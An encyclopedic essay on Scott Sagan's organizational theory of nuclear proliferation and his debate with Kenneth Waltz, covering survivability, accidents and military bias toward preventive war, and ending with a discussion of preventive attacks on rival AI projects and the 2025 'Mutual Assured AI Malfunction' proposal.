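# Scott Sagan's organizational theory of nuclear proliferation and military control of AI

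## Sagan's 1994 reply to Waltz: why militaries may undermine nuclear deterrence

Scott Sagan's organizational theory of nuclear proliferation holds that the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more likely, because the militaries that handle the weapons will often act in ways that undermine deterrence. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, set out the theory in the journal *International Security* in 1994, in reply to Kenneth Waltz. Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, had argued since 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states would make the world more peaceful. The two published their essays together in 1995 as *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*, with further editions in 2002 and 2012. They disagreed about whether a state will attack a rival's program before it matures and whether a military can safely hold a very dangerous technology,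 and both questions now arise for advanced AI.

### Waltz's case and the conditions it depends on

Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that governments fight when they expect to win with acceptable losses, or at least to survive losing. In a conventional war, a leader is unsure whether he will win, but in a nuclear war he is unsure whether his country will still exist, and Waltz thought nobody would be tempted to attack under that kind of doubt. Leaders don't need a precise estimate of the enemy's strength to be deterred, since it hardly matters whether retaliation would destroy two cities or ten. They don't need to be unusually wise either. Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, both known for recklessness, became cautious when foreign punishment might have removed them from power.

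Waltz therefore argued that small and poor states can deter strong ones. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to know how many warheads the victim had, where each one was, and that the victim would not move or fire any of them before the strike landed. Ten real weapons and ten dummies might be enough to leave the attacker unsure. This is rational deterrence theory, the view that states avoid attacking nuclear-armed rivals because any leader can see how much damage retaliation would do. Waltz concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons "is more to be welcomed than feared".

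Sagan asks what has to happen in practice for the fear of nuclear war to keep the peace. In *More Will Be Worse*, the revised text of his article in the book's second edition, Sagan (2002) finds three conditions for this in Waltz's framework. A state that already has the bomb must not start a preventive war while its rival is still building one. Both sides must then acquire second-strike forces, which are weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. And nobody may set off a weapon by accident or without authority.

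Waltz's own 1981 list of conditions was slightly different. He dealt with preventive war separately, and he required that a force be able to survive without firing early on what might be a false alarm, a hazard Sagan discusses under both survivability and accidents. They mainly disagree about whether states will meet the conditions. Waltz expects them to because doing so is obviously in their interest. Sagan thinks this confuses advice with prediction, because what a rational state ought to do is a poor guide to what a government acting through its military will do.

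### What large organizations do

Sagan therefore focuses on the organizations that store, move and aim nuclear weapons, rather than treating the state as a single calculating actor. He draws on organization theory, the study of how routines, limited information and internal conflict shape what large organizations do.

Sagan takes the idea of bounded rationality from organization theory. No organization can weigh every option, so its members rely on standard procedures and rules of thumb. They "satisfice", meaning they accept the first option that looks good enough. They look for information where their training and experience lead them to expect it. They also come to treat a measurable target as the goal, so a bomber base might meet every readiness figure and still be easy to destroy in a surprise attack.

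Sagan also adopts the idea that conflict over goals is normal inside any large organization. He quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who compared firms in which sales and production are always at odds. In the armed forces, a weapons crew and its commander have different goals, as do a single service and the general staff. Even a service that pursues its own interests sensibly can produce a result that no national leader would have chosen. Sagan's argument depends on weak or inattentive civilian control, rather than on the stupid or unstable rulers who worried earlier critics of deterrence. He thinks outside checks can correct these organizational tendencies, including the preference for preventive war that he attributes to officers.

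Most of Sagan's evidence is American, partly because more records are available there. He also regards the United States as a tough test because its military is highly professional and under strong, long-established civilian control. He reasons that problems found there should be worse elsewhere. This is plausible for a service's neglect of survivability, which weak civilian control would make harder to correct. The inference is weaker for accidents, because their risk also depends on an arsenal's size and readiness to fire. The Cold War United States was extreme in both, so its record may overstate the danger for a country with a dozen bombs in storage.

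### Why a military might build forces that cannot survive

Waltz expected that states could easily build survivable forces, since warheads are small, light and simple to hide. But he also thought both superpowers had built far more weapons than deterrence required, which he blamed on decades of "fuzzy thinking". Sagan replied that if such thinking can lead a state to build too many weapons, it can presumably also lead it to build the wrong kind.

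Sagan gives several reasons why militaries may fail to build nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. Concrete shelters and missile-carrying trains cost money that a service would rather spend on more missiles and aircraft. New ways of basing weapons often require new missions and units, which officers attached to the traditional ones resist. Commanders who plan to strike first or launch on warning see little use in forces that can survive an attack. Military routines create patterns that enemy intelligence can detect. And because organizations seldom review a practice that seems to be working, a weakness may go unnoticed until the enemy exploits it.

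The clearest case is the basing of American bombers. In the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, planned to send them in a crisis to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. The plan carried over habits from the Second World War, when the bombers' bases had faced no threat from the air. Now a surprise Soviet strike could destroy the bases, and they were more vulnerable because air force rules called for placing facilities close together to save on utilities, pipelines and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out the danger, but SAC officers resisted, fearing outside interference and embarrassment before Congress. The air force switched to bases at home and refueling in the air only after the analysts went around SAC and briefed the air force's senior leaders.

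The navy's leaders were no keener on Polaris, the missile that became the least vulnerable part of the US arsenal. In the early 1950s they feared that missiles would take money from the budget for ships, and wanted SAC to pay for them. Submariners thought their job was to sink ships with torpedoes. The program's supporters within the navy had to seek an endorsement from the Killian Committee, a group of civilian outsiders.

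Much the same happened with the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which the air force neglected because it was devoted to the piloted bomber. As late as 1956, General Curtis LeMay ranked the ICBM sixth among the weapons he wanted, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. The program received adequate funding after the Killian Committee called for making it a national priority and civilian Pentagon officials threatened to set up a separate agency to oversee it.

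In each of these cases, the weakness was repaired. The cases support Sagan's claim that the services would have been slow to repair it alone, and they are equally good evidence that outside criticism works where a government allows it. They also fit his point about internal conflict better than the idea that everyone in the military thinks alike, since Polaris had supporters in the navy and it took air force generals to change SAC's plans.

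In most of his foreign cases, military routines exposed what was meant to be secret. Soviet crews in Cuba in 1962 laid out their air defense batteries in the same Star of David pattern they used at home, and American photo-interpreters recognized it. In the Soviet Union, they gave away the locations of secret missile silos by ringing each one with triple fences and building approach roads with wide curves for long transporters. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, found that Pakistani road crews repeated the error decades later, with wide-radius roads outside the garages that hid M-11 missiles at the Sargodha base. The Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages over an undersea cable that served its missile submarines, and a sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor there. American submariners found the cable, tapped it and learned the submarines' patrol plans.

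In a non-nuclear case, such a habit left Egypt's air force open to attack in June 1967. Its fighters flew a defensive patrol at dawn, when commanders expected any Israeli attack, and landed at 7:30. The Israelis, who had watched the routine, struck at 7:45 and destroyed most of the force.

China is the hardest case to interpret. It tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s, even though Soviet leaders threatened it in 1969. Sagan partly blames technical trouble and the Cultural Revolution, but he also blames the officers in charge of the missiles, who kept asking for more and did little to protect the ones they had. China successfully camouflaged its missiles and based them in caves only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's report in 1975. Waltz had used China to make the opposite point. He wrote that even if Soviet planners had located virtually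 every Chinese missile and aircraft, that would not have been good enough, because a few survivors could still have reached Russian cities. The facts are consistent with both arguments, since China's military left its forces exposed for years and nobody attacked them. The case shows that a military can neglect to protect its nuclear weapons, as Sagan argued, but it doesn't settle how much vulnerability deterrence can tolerate.

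### Normal accidents and the limits of safety

Waltz discussed safety briefly in 1981, well before Sagan's challenge. He observed that every nuclear power had gone through a period when its weapons were crude and presumably hard to control. For the United States, the Soviet Union and China, that period coincided with their worst hostility, and all of them had managed. He asked why new nuclear states should find it harder. A state able to build a bomb has skilled scientists and engineers, he argued, and it has "every incentive" to take care because a stray warhead could bring retaliation.

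High reliability theory, a school of organizational research, offers some support for this confidence. Its researchers studied demanding operations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and concluded that well-run organizations can handle hazardous technology with very few serious failures. Such organizations build in backup devices, correct their procedures after each mistake, and train and discipline their people into a culture of reliability.

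Perrow had come to a gloomier view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear power plants, petrochemical works, oil tankers and similar systems. He attributed the danger to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack in which to stop and think. A mistake tends to stay local in a loosely coupled system. Where both properties are present, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone can step in, so a serious accident becomes likely over time even if every operator is competent. Perrow called this a normal accident. Large nuclear arsenals have both properties. Their warning and command networks are necessarily complex, and their designers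 couple them tightly so that crews can retaliate promptly under attack. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, later applied the same reasoning to nuclear alert and launch systems.

To this Sagan added politics, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Some people in any organization put safety first, while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. Seen this way, the remedies of high reliability theory can go wrong:

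- Backups make a system more complicated and harder to see into, and may hide a flaw common to all of them. Organizations install them anyway, to be seen doing something after an accident or because a new device brings a unit money and staff.
- Learning suffers from the politics of blame. It is cheaper for senior officers to fire an operator than to change a bad procedure, and operators who know this keep quiet about near misses.
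- A strong culture can breed contempt for outside critics and a concern for reputation that ends in cover-ups.

Sagan's best-known evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten ICBMs for test flights. When the alert began, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of them. On October 26, officers launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test without checking again with Washington. Nobody had thought about how the launch would look to a Soviet observer who knew about the other nine.

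At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own, a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators arrived after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. On October 28, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The error became clear when no explosion occurred. A test tape simulating an attack had been fed into a live radar system, and the operators had mistaken it for a real attack.

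Only the Tampa alarm is a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense, because its parts worked as designed but interacted in an unplanned way. At Malmstrom, crews put readiness above the rules and then hid the violations, which fits the political side of Sagan's theory. On Sagan's evidence, none of the three incidents came close to producing a launch order, and a defender of Waltz can fairly say that other safeguards held. It is harder for that defender to explain why the commands left the procedures unchanged and repeated many of the same accident-prone operations in the nuclear alert of October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war.

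A bomber patrol over Thule, Greenland, shows how a backup can create the danger it is meant to prevent. The United States had built a radar station at Thule to detect Soviet missiles. If the link to the station went dead, SAC would not know whether the equipment had failed or an attack had begun. NORAD therefore placed sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted its own source of warning and kept a B-52 circling overhead, armed with thermonuclear weapons because it was part of the airborne alert force. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had detonated, the sensors would have falsely indicated a Soviet attack. According to Sagan, nobody at SAC headquarters or in the Pentagon had imagined this. Civilians canceled the airborne alert in 1968 after a series of B-52 crashes, but SAC kept planning to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

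Sagan grants that the services did better than anyone should reasonably have expected, though worse than the public knew. He does not conclude that they were incompetent, and writes that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety". Milan reproduces this passage, from the end of the book, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

### Why newcomers may have more accidents

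Waltz had asked why new nuclear states should find control harder than the old ones did. Sagan gives five reasons.

Poorer states can afford fewer safety devices and will keep crude designs for longer. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors in Iraq found a bomb design so packed with uranium that one inspector thought a rifle bullet might have set the bomb off.

Secrecy makes the safety problem worse. Governments that build weapons covertly divide the work among isolated groups, so nobody reviews safety as a whole, and without public debate, military and bureaucratic interests go unchallenged. These governments also cannot run the full-scale tests that engineers need to develop safe designs. South African engineers judged that their first device, which they had never tested, did not meet the safety, security and reliability standards they were then drawing up.

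Nuclear rivals that share a border have more tightly coupled systems because they have less time to check a warning. Washington and Moscow had many hours in the bomber age and about thirty minutes once they had ICBMs. Their warning time fell below ten minutes only in the 1970s, after long practice. India and Pakistan, or the two Koreas, start with very little time.

Fear of losing the leadership to a first strike pushes rulers to delegate launch authority in advance. Saddam Hussein did this in the Gulf War, although Waltz's supporters thought that leaders afraid of coups never would. He gave senior officers of Iraq's Special Security Organization authority over twenty-five missiles with biological warheads, along with fifty chemical warheads, and told them to fire at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. They could treat loss of contact with the capital as evidence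 of an attack. During that war American bombs hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the blast was so large that both Soviet and Israeli officials contacted Washington about it. On another occasion someone announced over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". An Iraqi officer who mistakenly believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack would have been under orders to fire.

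Political unrest is the last of the five. Waltz had asked whom the factions in a civil war would aim a nuclear weapon at. Sagan replies that the dangers are fighting around a weapons base, sabotage by unpaid staff, and hasty transport or testing. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired eight hundred kilometers across China because the weapons program needed a visible success to protect it from the radicals.

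Much of this argument relies on analogy. Iraq's delegated weapons were chemical and biological, and Sagan conceded in 2002 that no new nuclear state had yet had a catastrophic accident. His evidence from South Asia is more direct. Just before Pakistan's first nuclear tests in May 1998, intelligence officers told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to strike the test site. The warning was false, and it remains unclear whether the officers believed it or invented it to hurry him into testing. The director of India's main weapons research center appointed the safety board that was supposed to monitor him. Sagan admits that both arsenals are smaller and simpler than those of the superpowers, and that in peacetime India, and probably Pakistan, stores warheads apart from missiles and aircraft. He wants outsiders to help keep the arsenals this way by sharing methods for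 secure storage and for screening personnel, while withholding anything that might persuade a government that it could safely hold its forces on high alert.

### A dispute about rare events

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which seems to support Waltz. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, reviewed several studies of newer nuclear rivals and agreed that outcomes so far fit Waltz's predictions better than Sagan's. But he denied that this settles the debate, because the dispute is about a low-probability event. A theory that is right 99 percent of the time may still be a disastrous basis for policy if the exception is a nuclear war. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because one failure would be enough to vindicate Sagan.

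That advantage has a drawback, because a prediction that deterrence will break down someday, with no date attached, is very hard to refute. Knopf avoids this problem by treating Waltz's and Sagan's theories as complementary. In this account, most governments will behave roughly as Waltz expects most of the time, and organizational failings explain where and how exceptions could occur. Sagan's evidence supports this weaker claim, but not his own claim that such failings "will lead to deterrence failures".

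*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the second edition in The National Interest, raises a different objection. It argues that Sagan concedes Waltz's central claim by attributing all the danger to bad management, which implies that well-managed nuclear weapons do keep the peace. The reviewer doubts that even well-managed weapons would do so, because two states with perfectly safe and survivable forces might each expect the other to back down in a crisis and so keep escalating. Sagan's chapter does not address this possibility, because he takes his three conditions from Waltz's framework and tests only whether armed forces will meet them.

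## Do officers favor preventive war? The Cold War record and later tests

A government starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to be stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. In a preemptive attack, a government strikes first because it believes an enemy attack is about to start. A state still building its first bomb cannot use one yet, so the usual argument for attacking its program is preventive. Sagan claims that officers find such arguments more persuasive than civilians do.

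Waltz thought such attacks unlikely. He accepted that a strike might look attractive while a rival's program was young, since the rival could not retaliate with a nuclear weapon. But unless the attacker destroyed the country's whole potential for nuclear development, the program would resume. The attacker would have to strike again or occupy the country, and Waltz considered either "forbiddingly difficult". Once the rival had even a rudimentary arsenal, fear of retaliation would rule out an attack.

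### Why officers might prefer to fight now

Sagan gives five reasons to expect a military bias toward preventive war. Officers tend more than civilians to assume that war will come eventually, partly because of who chooses a military career and partly because of what the military teaches them. If war is inevitable, it makes sense to fight while the enemy is weak. Officers also learn to define victory narrowly, as the defeat of the enemy's forces, and so give less weight to the diplomatic, moral and domestic political costs of winning.

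Officers also prefer offensive doctrines, which are plans that rely on attacking first or seizing the initiative. An attacking force can follow its own complex plan under conditions it has chosen, while the enemy has to improvise. The attacker can also concentrate its strength, which may reduce casualties and bring a clear result instead of a stalemate. A preventive war has all these advantages because the attacker chooses when it starts.

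Finally, officers give little thought to what follows a victory. They plan incrementally, so they focus on the coming campaign, and they regard managing the postwar world as the politicians' job.

These reasons lead to different expectations about soldiers who go into politics. If selection and training make officers believe that war is inevitable, a general who becomes president should still believe it. If officers favor preventive war because their job is narrow, he should change his mind once he is responsible for the aftermath.

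### American officers and the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

Most of Sagan's evidence comes from the first decade of the Cold War. In a top-secret report of September 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the American armed services, called for readiness to act abroad "to anticipate and prevent attack". They warned against a "misguided and perilous idea of avoiding an aggressive attitude" that would let an enemy strike first. The chiefs were describing a moment when an enemy was visibly gathering its forces, which is closer to preemption, though Sagan treats the report as support for preventive war.

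The Truman administration set a clearer limit in April 1950, in a policy paper known as NSC-68. Intelligence estimates suggested that an American atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender or stop it from dominating most of Eurasia. Many Americans would find the attack repugnant. So would the allies, especially in Western Europe, and their reaction would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. NSC-68 therefore ruled out an attack unless an enemy blow was "on its way or about to be delivered", which allowed preemption but not preventive war.

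That September, President Harry Truman fired Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, for advocating preventive war to the press. Anderson had told a *New York Times* reporter that, given the order, he could destroy Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week. According to Sagan, Anderson said of Christ, "I think I could explain to Him that I had saved civilization." Senior officers were much more careful in public after that, but six air force generals, including Curtis LeMay and Nathan Twining, privately expressed sympathy for preventive nuclear war, and official air force manuals continued to support the idea. Because all six were from the air force, Sagan's finding may partly reflect the outlook of the service that would have carried out the attack.

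Preventive war came up again when President Dwight Eisenhower's new administration reviewed American strategy. In August 1953 Twining, by then the air force's chief of staff, sent the JCS a memorandum called "The Coming National Crisis". He warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, whose survival would then depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". Sagan calls this a recommendation to attack. Twining was slightly more guarded, asking that the armed forces be ready to support decisions that "might involve general war", but his wording leaves little doubt that he favored attacking.

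The Air War College produced a more detailed study, Project Control, in 1953 and 1954. Under the plan, the United States would take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe, gave up its alliance with China and dissolved the Cominform, the body through which it coordinated European communist parties. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the JCS, responded enthusiastically to a briefing in July 1954. State Department officials complained that the plan was "simply another version of preventive war".

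Eisenhower also heard a briefing in mid-1954 on a report by a JCS study group. According to a memorandum of the time, the group favored deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the continental United States. Radford presented the chiefs' final position to the National Security Council that November. He acknowledged that official policy prohibited preventive war, but said the chiefs could "guarantee" a successful outcome only if a nuclear war came before "Soviet achievement of atomic plenty".

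Eisenhower rejected preventive war, though Sagan finds that he had no moral objection to it. He doubted that war was inevitable, because he trusted American deterrence and hoped that containment would eventually lead to the Soviet system's overthrow from within. He also questioned the use of winning. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers to imagine everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok as "just an area of starvation and disaster". "Gain such a victory," he said, "and what do you do with it?" He expected that even a successful first strike would lead to a long conventional war and leave the United States with a dictatorial government.

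Eisenhower was a career soldier who had commanded the Allied armies in Western Europe in the Second World War. His refusal to wage preventive war counts against the idea that military training fixes a person's view of it for life. It fits Sagan's point about narrow jobs much better, because as president he had to think about the devastation a war would leave. He was not generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The reviewer in The National Interest notes that Eisenhower thought the United States would have to use everything it had if war broke out in Europe.

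Sagan does not say that the United States came close to attacking. He also reports that after China intervened in Korea in late November 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both recommended against using the atomic bomb on the peninsula. Some civilians wanted preventive war too, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and Navy Secretary Francis Matthews. But officers were its main and most persistent advocates inside the government, and they kept returning to the idea after civilian leaders had ruled against it. Sagan suggests that they might have prevailed if the two presidents had not taken a broader view. The documents cannot confirm this, but they show that fear of retaliation, which Waltz expected to deter any leader, did not stop senior officers from arguing for war after the Soviet Union had the bomb.

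### Plans against China

In the early 1960s American officials considered destroying China's nuclear program. The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged a conventional strike feasible and recommended that the government also consider using nuclear weapons. Senior State Department officials expected China to remain weak and cautious even with a bomb, and thought an unprovoked attack would damage America's reputation. The government rejected the military's position, but civilian officials were willing to consider a preventive attack if the risks were low enough. Officials in both the Kennedy and Johnson administrations asked Moscow to join in a strike or at least tolerate one. Moscow refused, and the fear that it might retaliate became a major reason for leaving China alone.

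The Soviet Union prepared for its own preventive strike, against China, in the summer and fall of 1969. Its air force went on alert and practiced bombing targets that resembled Chinese nuclear facilities. China had tested a bomb five years earlier, so by Waltz's argument the Soviet Union should no longer have been tempted to attack. The Politburo declined to approve the attack, as Waltz would have predicted, but Sagan attributes its restraint at least partly to the United States, which had alerted its nuclear forces. China's few weapons may therefore not have been what deterred the Politburo.

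### Pakistan, India and the Brasstacks crisis

Pakistan's armed forces have directly ruled the country for long periods, and its generals argued for preventive war before either country had nuclear weapons. In the fall of 1962 they urged President Mohammed Ayub Khan to attack India while the Indian army was fighting China. Ayub, a soldier himself, refused. Three years later his government went to war, hoping to conquer Kashmir before India completed an expected military build-up. Sagan cites both episodes as signs of a military bias toward preventive war. But the same ruler made opposite choices, so military rule alone cannot explain them.

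India keeps its armed forces under strict civilian control, so it should be a safer case. In the early 1980s, senior Indian officers recommended an attack on Pakistan's nuclear facility at Kahuta, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi rejected the plan after considering it. In late 1986, the army began Brasstacks, an exercise in Rajasthan with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Commanders issued live ammunition, and the exercise was to end with a simulated counteroffensive into Pakistan. The Pakistani military feared a real invasion and alerted its forces. The crisis ended only after the two prime ministers spoke by telephone and Pakistan sent envoys to India.

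The usual explanation is that Brasstacks was an accident, in which each side mistook the other's defensive moves for preparations to attack. Sagan proposed a different explanation in a 1997 letter to *International Security*. Reasoning from organization theory, he suggested that General Krishnaswami Sundarji, the Indian army's chief of staff, had wanted a pretext to destroy Pakistan's nuclear program. Sagan was replying to David Karl, who had criticized the pessimists' view of emerging nuclear powers in the previous winter's issue. The political scientist Peter Feaver also replied to Karl. *Israeli Nuclear Weapons and War in the Middle East* (Harden 1997), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, cites Feaver's letter for the concern that secret programs raise the risk of unauthorized use in a crisis.

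Two books published in 2000 supported this guess. In one, a senior military associate of Sundarji said that the general had designed the exercise to provoke a Pakistani response, so that India could go on the offensive. In the other, a memoir, Lieutenant General P. N. Hoon, who led India's Western Army at the time, wrote that "Brasstacks was no military exercise" and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had not known of the plans for war. Sagan also describes a January 1987 meeting at which Gandhi considered attacking first. Sundarji argued that India could protect its cities from a Pakistani counterattack, but when questioned he could not say how. A defense ministry adviser argued that there was too much to lose, and his view prevailed.

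Sagan deserves some credit for inferring a general's hidden motive before witnesses described it. Still, the evidence is fellow officers' recollections of one man, published more than a decade later. If they are right, a general tried to manufacture a war despite strong civilian control, though civilians stopped him in time.

### Two reactors in the Middle East

Harden, a US Air Force major, tested Waltz's and Sagan's theories on two planned attacks. Egypt drew up plans to strike Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, but President Gamal Abdel Nasser, a former army officer like Eisenhower, decided against it because of competing interests. Harden took the plans as evidence of military bias and Nasser's decision as evidence of the calculation Waltz expected.

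In 1981 Israel, under Menachem Begin, bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. An earlier Labor government had faced the same pressures to attack but held back, which suggests that the political leader's own judgment mattered a great deal. Harden could not establish how Israel reached its decision, and concluded that military bias may be necessary for such an attack but is not sufficient.

The raid bore out Waltz's warning that a limited strike might fail to end a nuclear program, though that risk did not deter Israel. According to an article in *International Security*, Iraq did not intend to use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. After the attack, Iraq began a much more determined effort to acquire the bomb, and it was on the verge of success when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the program.

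### Statistical tests of military influence

Waltz replied more generally that military leaders are no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Sagan conceded that this might be true of military interventions in general and confined his claim to preventive war. Case studies cannot show whether either pattern holds widely, because a researcher may notice the belligerent generals and overlook the cautious ones.

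Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, made the first quantitative test of whether officers are more cautious than civilian leaders about using force. One explanation for military caution is that combat makes soldiers wary of war. Another is that officers have strong incentives to promote force but hold back when civilians can punish them for failure. Sechser found that states with strong civilian control were, on average, less likely to start military action than states without it. On this evidence, Waltz could be right about American officers in crises but wrong to expect the same caution from officers whom nobody supervises. But Sechser compared whole governments, not the advice that officers gave, and his test covered armed conflicts of all kinds, not just preventive wars.

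Later comparisons among dictatorships have mostly found that military governments start more disputes than civilian ones, but researchers disagree about why. Officers are more likely to take power in countries that already face threats to their territory, and those countries have more occasions to fight. When researchers control for those threats, the link can disappear.

*The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* finds that dictatorships led by a single officer start wars more often than juntas, in which a group of officers governs together. It attributes the difference to the checks that junta members place on one another. If a warlike outlook shared by officers were the main cause, juntas should be about as dangerous as single officers. The finding therefore supports Sagan's emphasis on checks and balances more than his account of how soldiers think.

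Research on leaders' backgrounds also suggests that military experience does not have a single effect. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam 2014) used data on more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start militarized disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat. Leaders who had seen combat were no more belligerent than others, except where civilian control of the military was weak. If military training alone created the bias, combat veterans should show it too.

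Unlike these tests, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) isolates attacks on nuclear programs. It collects every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. It finds that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive in other ways, and they would accept serious consequences to prevent it. This weakens Waltz's claim that governments will not think such strikes worth the trouble. It does not test his stronger claim about rivals that already have the bomb, because the targets were states without nuclear weapons. It also offers little direct support for Sagan's theory, since Fuhrmann and Kreps explain the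 attacks by the threat a government perceives, which civilians can perceive as easily as generals.

Fuhrmann and Kreps later applied their findings to Iran in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. They noted that states rarely attack another country's nuclear program unless the two have a history of violent conflict, and that most attacks had come during existing wars. They were not surprised that Israel and the United States were considering a strike, but thought one was less likely than news coverage often implied.

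### The attacks on Iran in 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack later that month with Operation Midnight Hammer. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that American forces also used cyber capabilities in the operation. President Donald Trump had publicly threatened an attack, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power Reactors and the Next War* quotes his warning that Iran's centrifuges, which enrich uranium, would "blow up nicely in a deal" or "viciously" without one.

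The 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear program were preventive, because Iran had no nuclear weapon. In 2002 Sagan had named Iran as a country whose officers might one day start a preventive war. Its army and Revolutionary Guards had practiced offensive plans for chemical weapons while the central government apparently favored a more defensive doctrine. In 2025, however, elected civilians commanded the forces that attacked Iran.

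The decision to strike does not refute Sagan, who never denied that civilians could choose preventive attack. It would support him only if commanders pressed for the attack against civilian doubts. For the 1950s, he could settle that question with internal memoranda and council records, but governments usually keep such documents secret for decades. Trump's public threats show only that he himself was willing to attack.

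Sagan's claim holds up better as a claim about responsibility than about temperament. Officers whose job ends with military victory are more likely to propose preventive war, and may keep proposing it after a refusal. Leaders who must deal with the aftermath often reject it, as Eisenhower and Nasser did despite their military careers. Civilian control makes it harder for officers to get their way, but offers much less protection when the civilian in charge wants to attack.

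## Proposals to stop a rival's AI project by force, 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, researchers in the United States have debated whether a state would attack a rival's AI project to stop it, and whether threatening such attacks could keep the peace. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly all of them. Sagan's 1994 article predates this debate, so applying his theory to it is an inference.

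### How an AI race resembles the nuclear transition

Sagan's first condition for stable deterrence concerns the period when one state has the bomb and its rival is still building one. An AI race might produce a similar period if one country reached or neared AGI while another was still behind.

The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on a personal blog, compares a dominant power watching a challenger approach AGI with the United States watching the Soviet Union build its bomb. A large difference, the essay notes, is that other countries now have nuclear weapons, so a state that attacked an AGI project could suffer nuclear retaliation.

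By Waltz's reasoning, nuclear deterrence should protect American and Chinese data centers from attack. But it may not if leaders expect AGI to undermine it. An article in Lawfare argues that the most important geostrategic question about AGI is whether it will undermine nuclear deterrence, not who develops it. A country that loses the race can still deter an attack on its territory if its second-strike forces remain secure. But if a rival's AI could disable its nuclear arsenal, the country might lose that protection, and its leaders would have a reason to act while their weapons still worked.

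Progress toward AGI is also harder to observe than progress toward a bomb. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* notes that nuclear weapons require enrichment facilities and leave radiological signatures, while AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. Foreign intelligence agencies could find a large data center easily enough, but they would have more trouble learning how capable the systems inside it had become.

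AGI may not have a clear threshold either. A nuclear test shows that a country has a working device, but AGI might arrive gradually, with experts disagreeing about whether it had arrived. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that AGI's emergence may not be a discrete or observable event. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from this ambiguous period before AGI or from the speed of the race.

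Finally, an attacker has more options short of war. It could use a covert cyberattack to corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Such sabotage would be preventive but might never lead to fighting. Sagan's evidence concerns officers who wanted to bomb or invade, so it is a less certain guide to how officers would regard sabotage of this kind.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

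In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed a deterrence regime based on sabotage. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They called the regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

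They argue that a state that built and controlled superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. Rivals could begin with espionage, then covertly degrade training runs and launch cyberattacks on data centers, and finally destroy the facilities physically. Each state would know that its own bid for dominance would probably provoke such measures.

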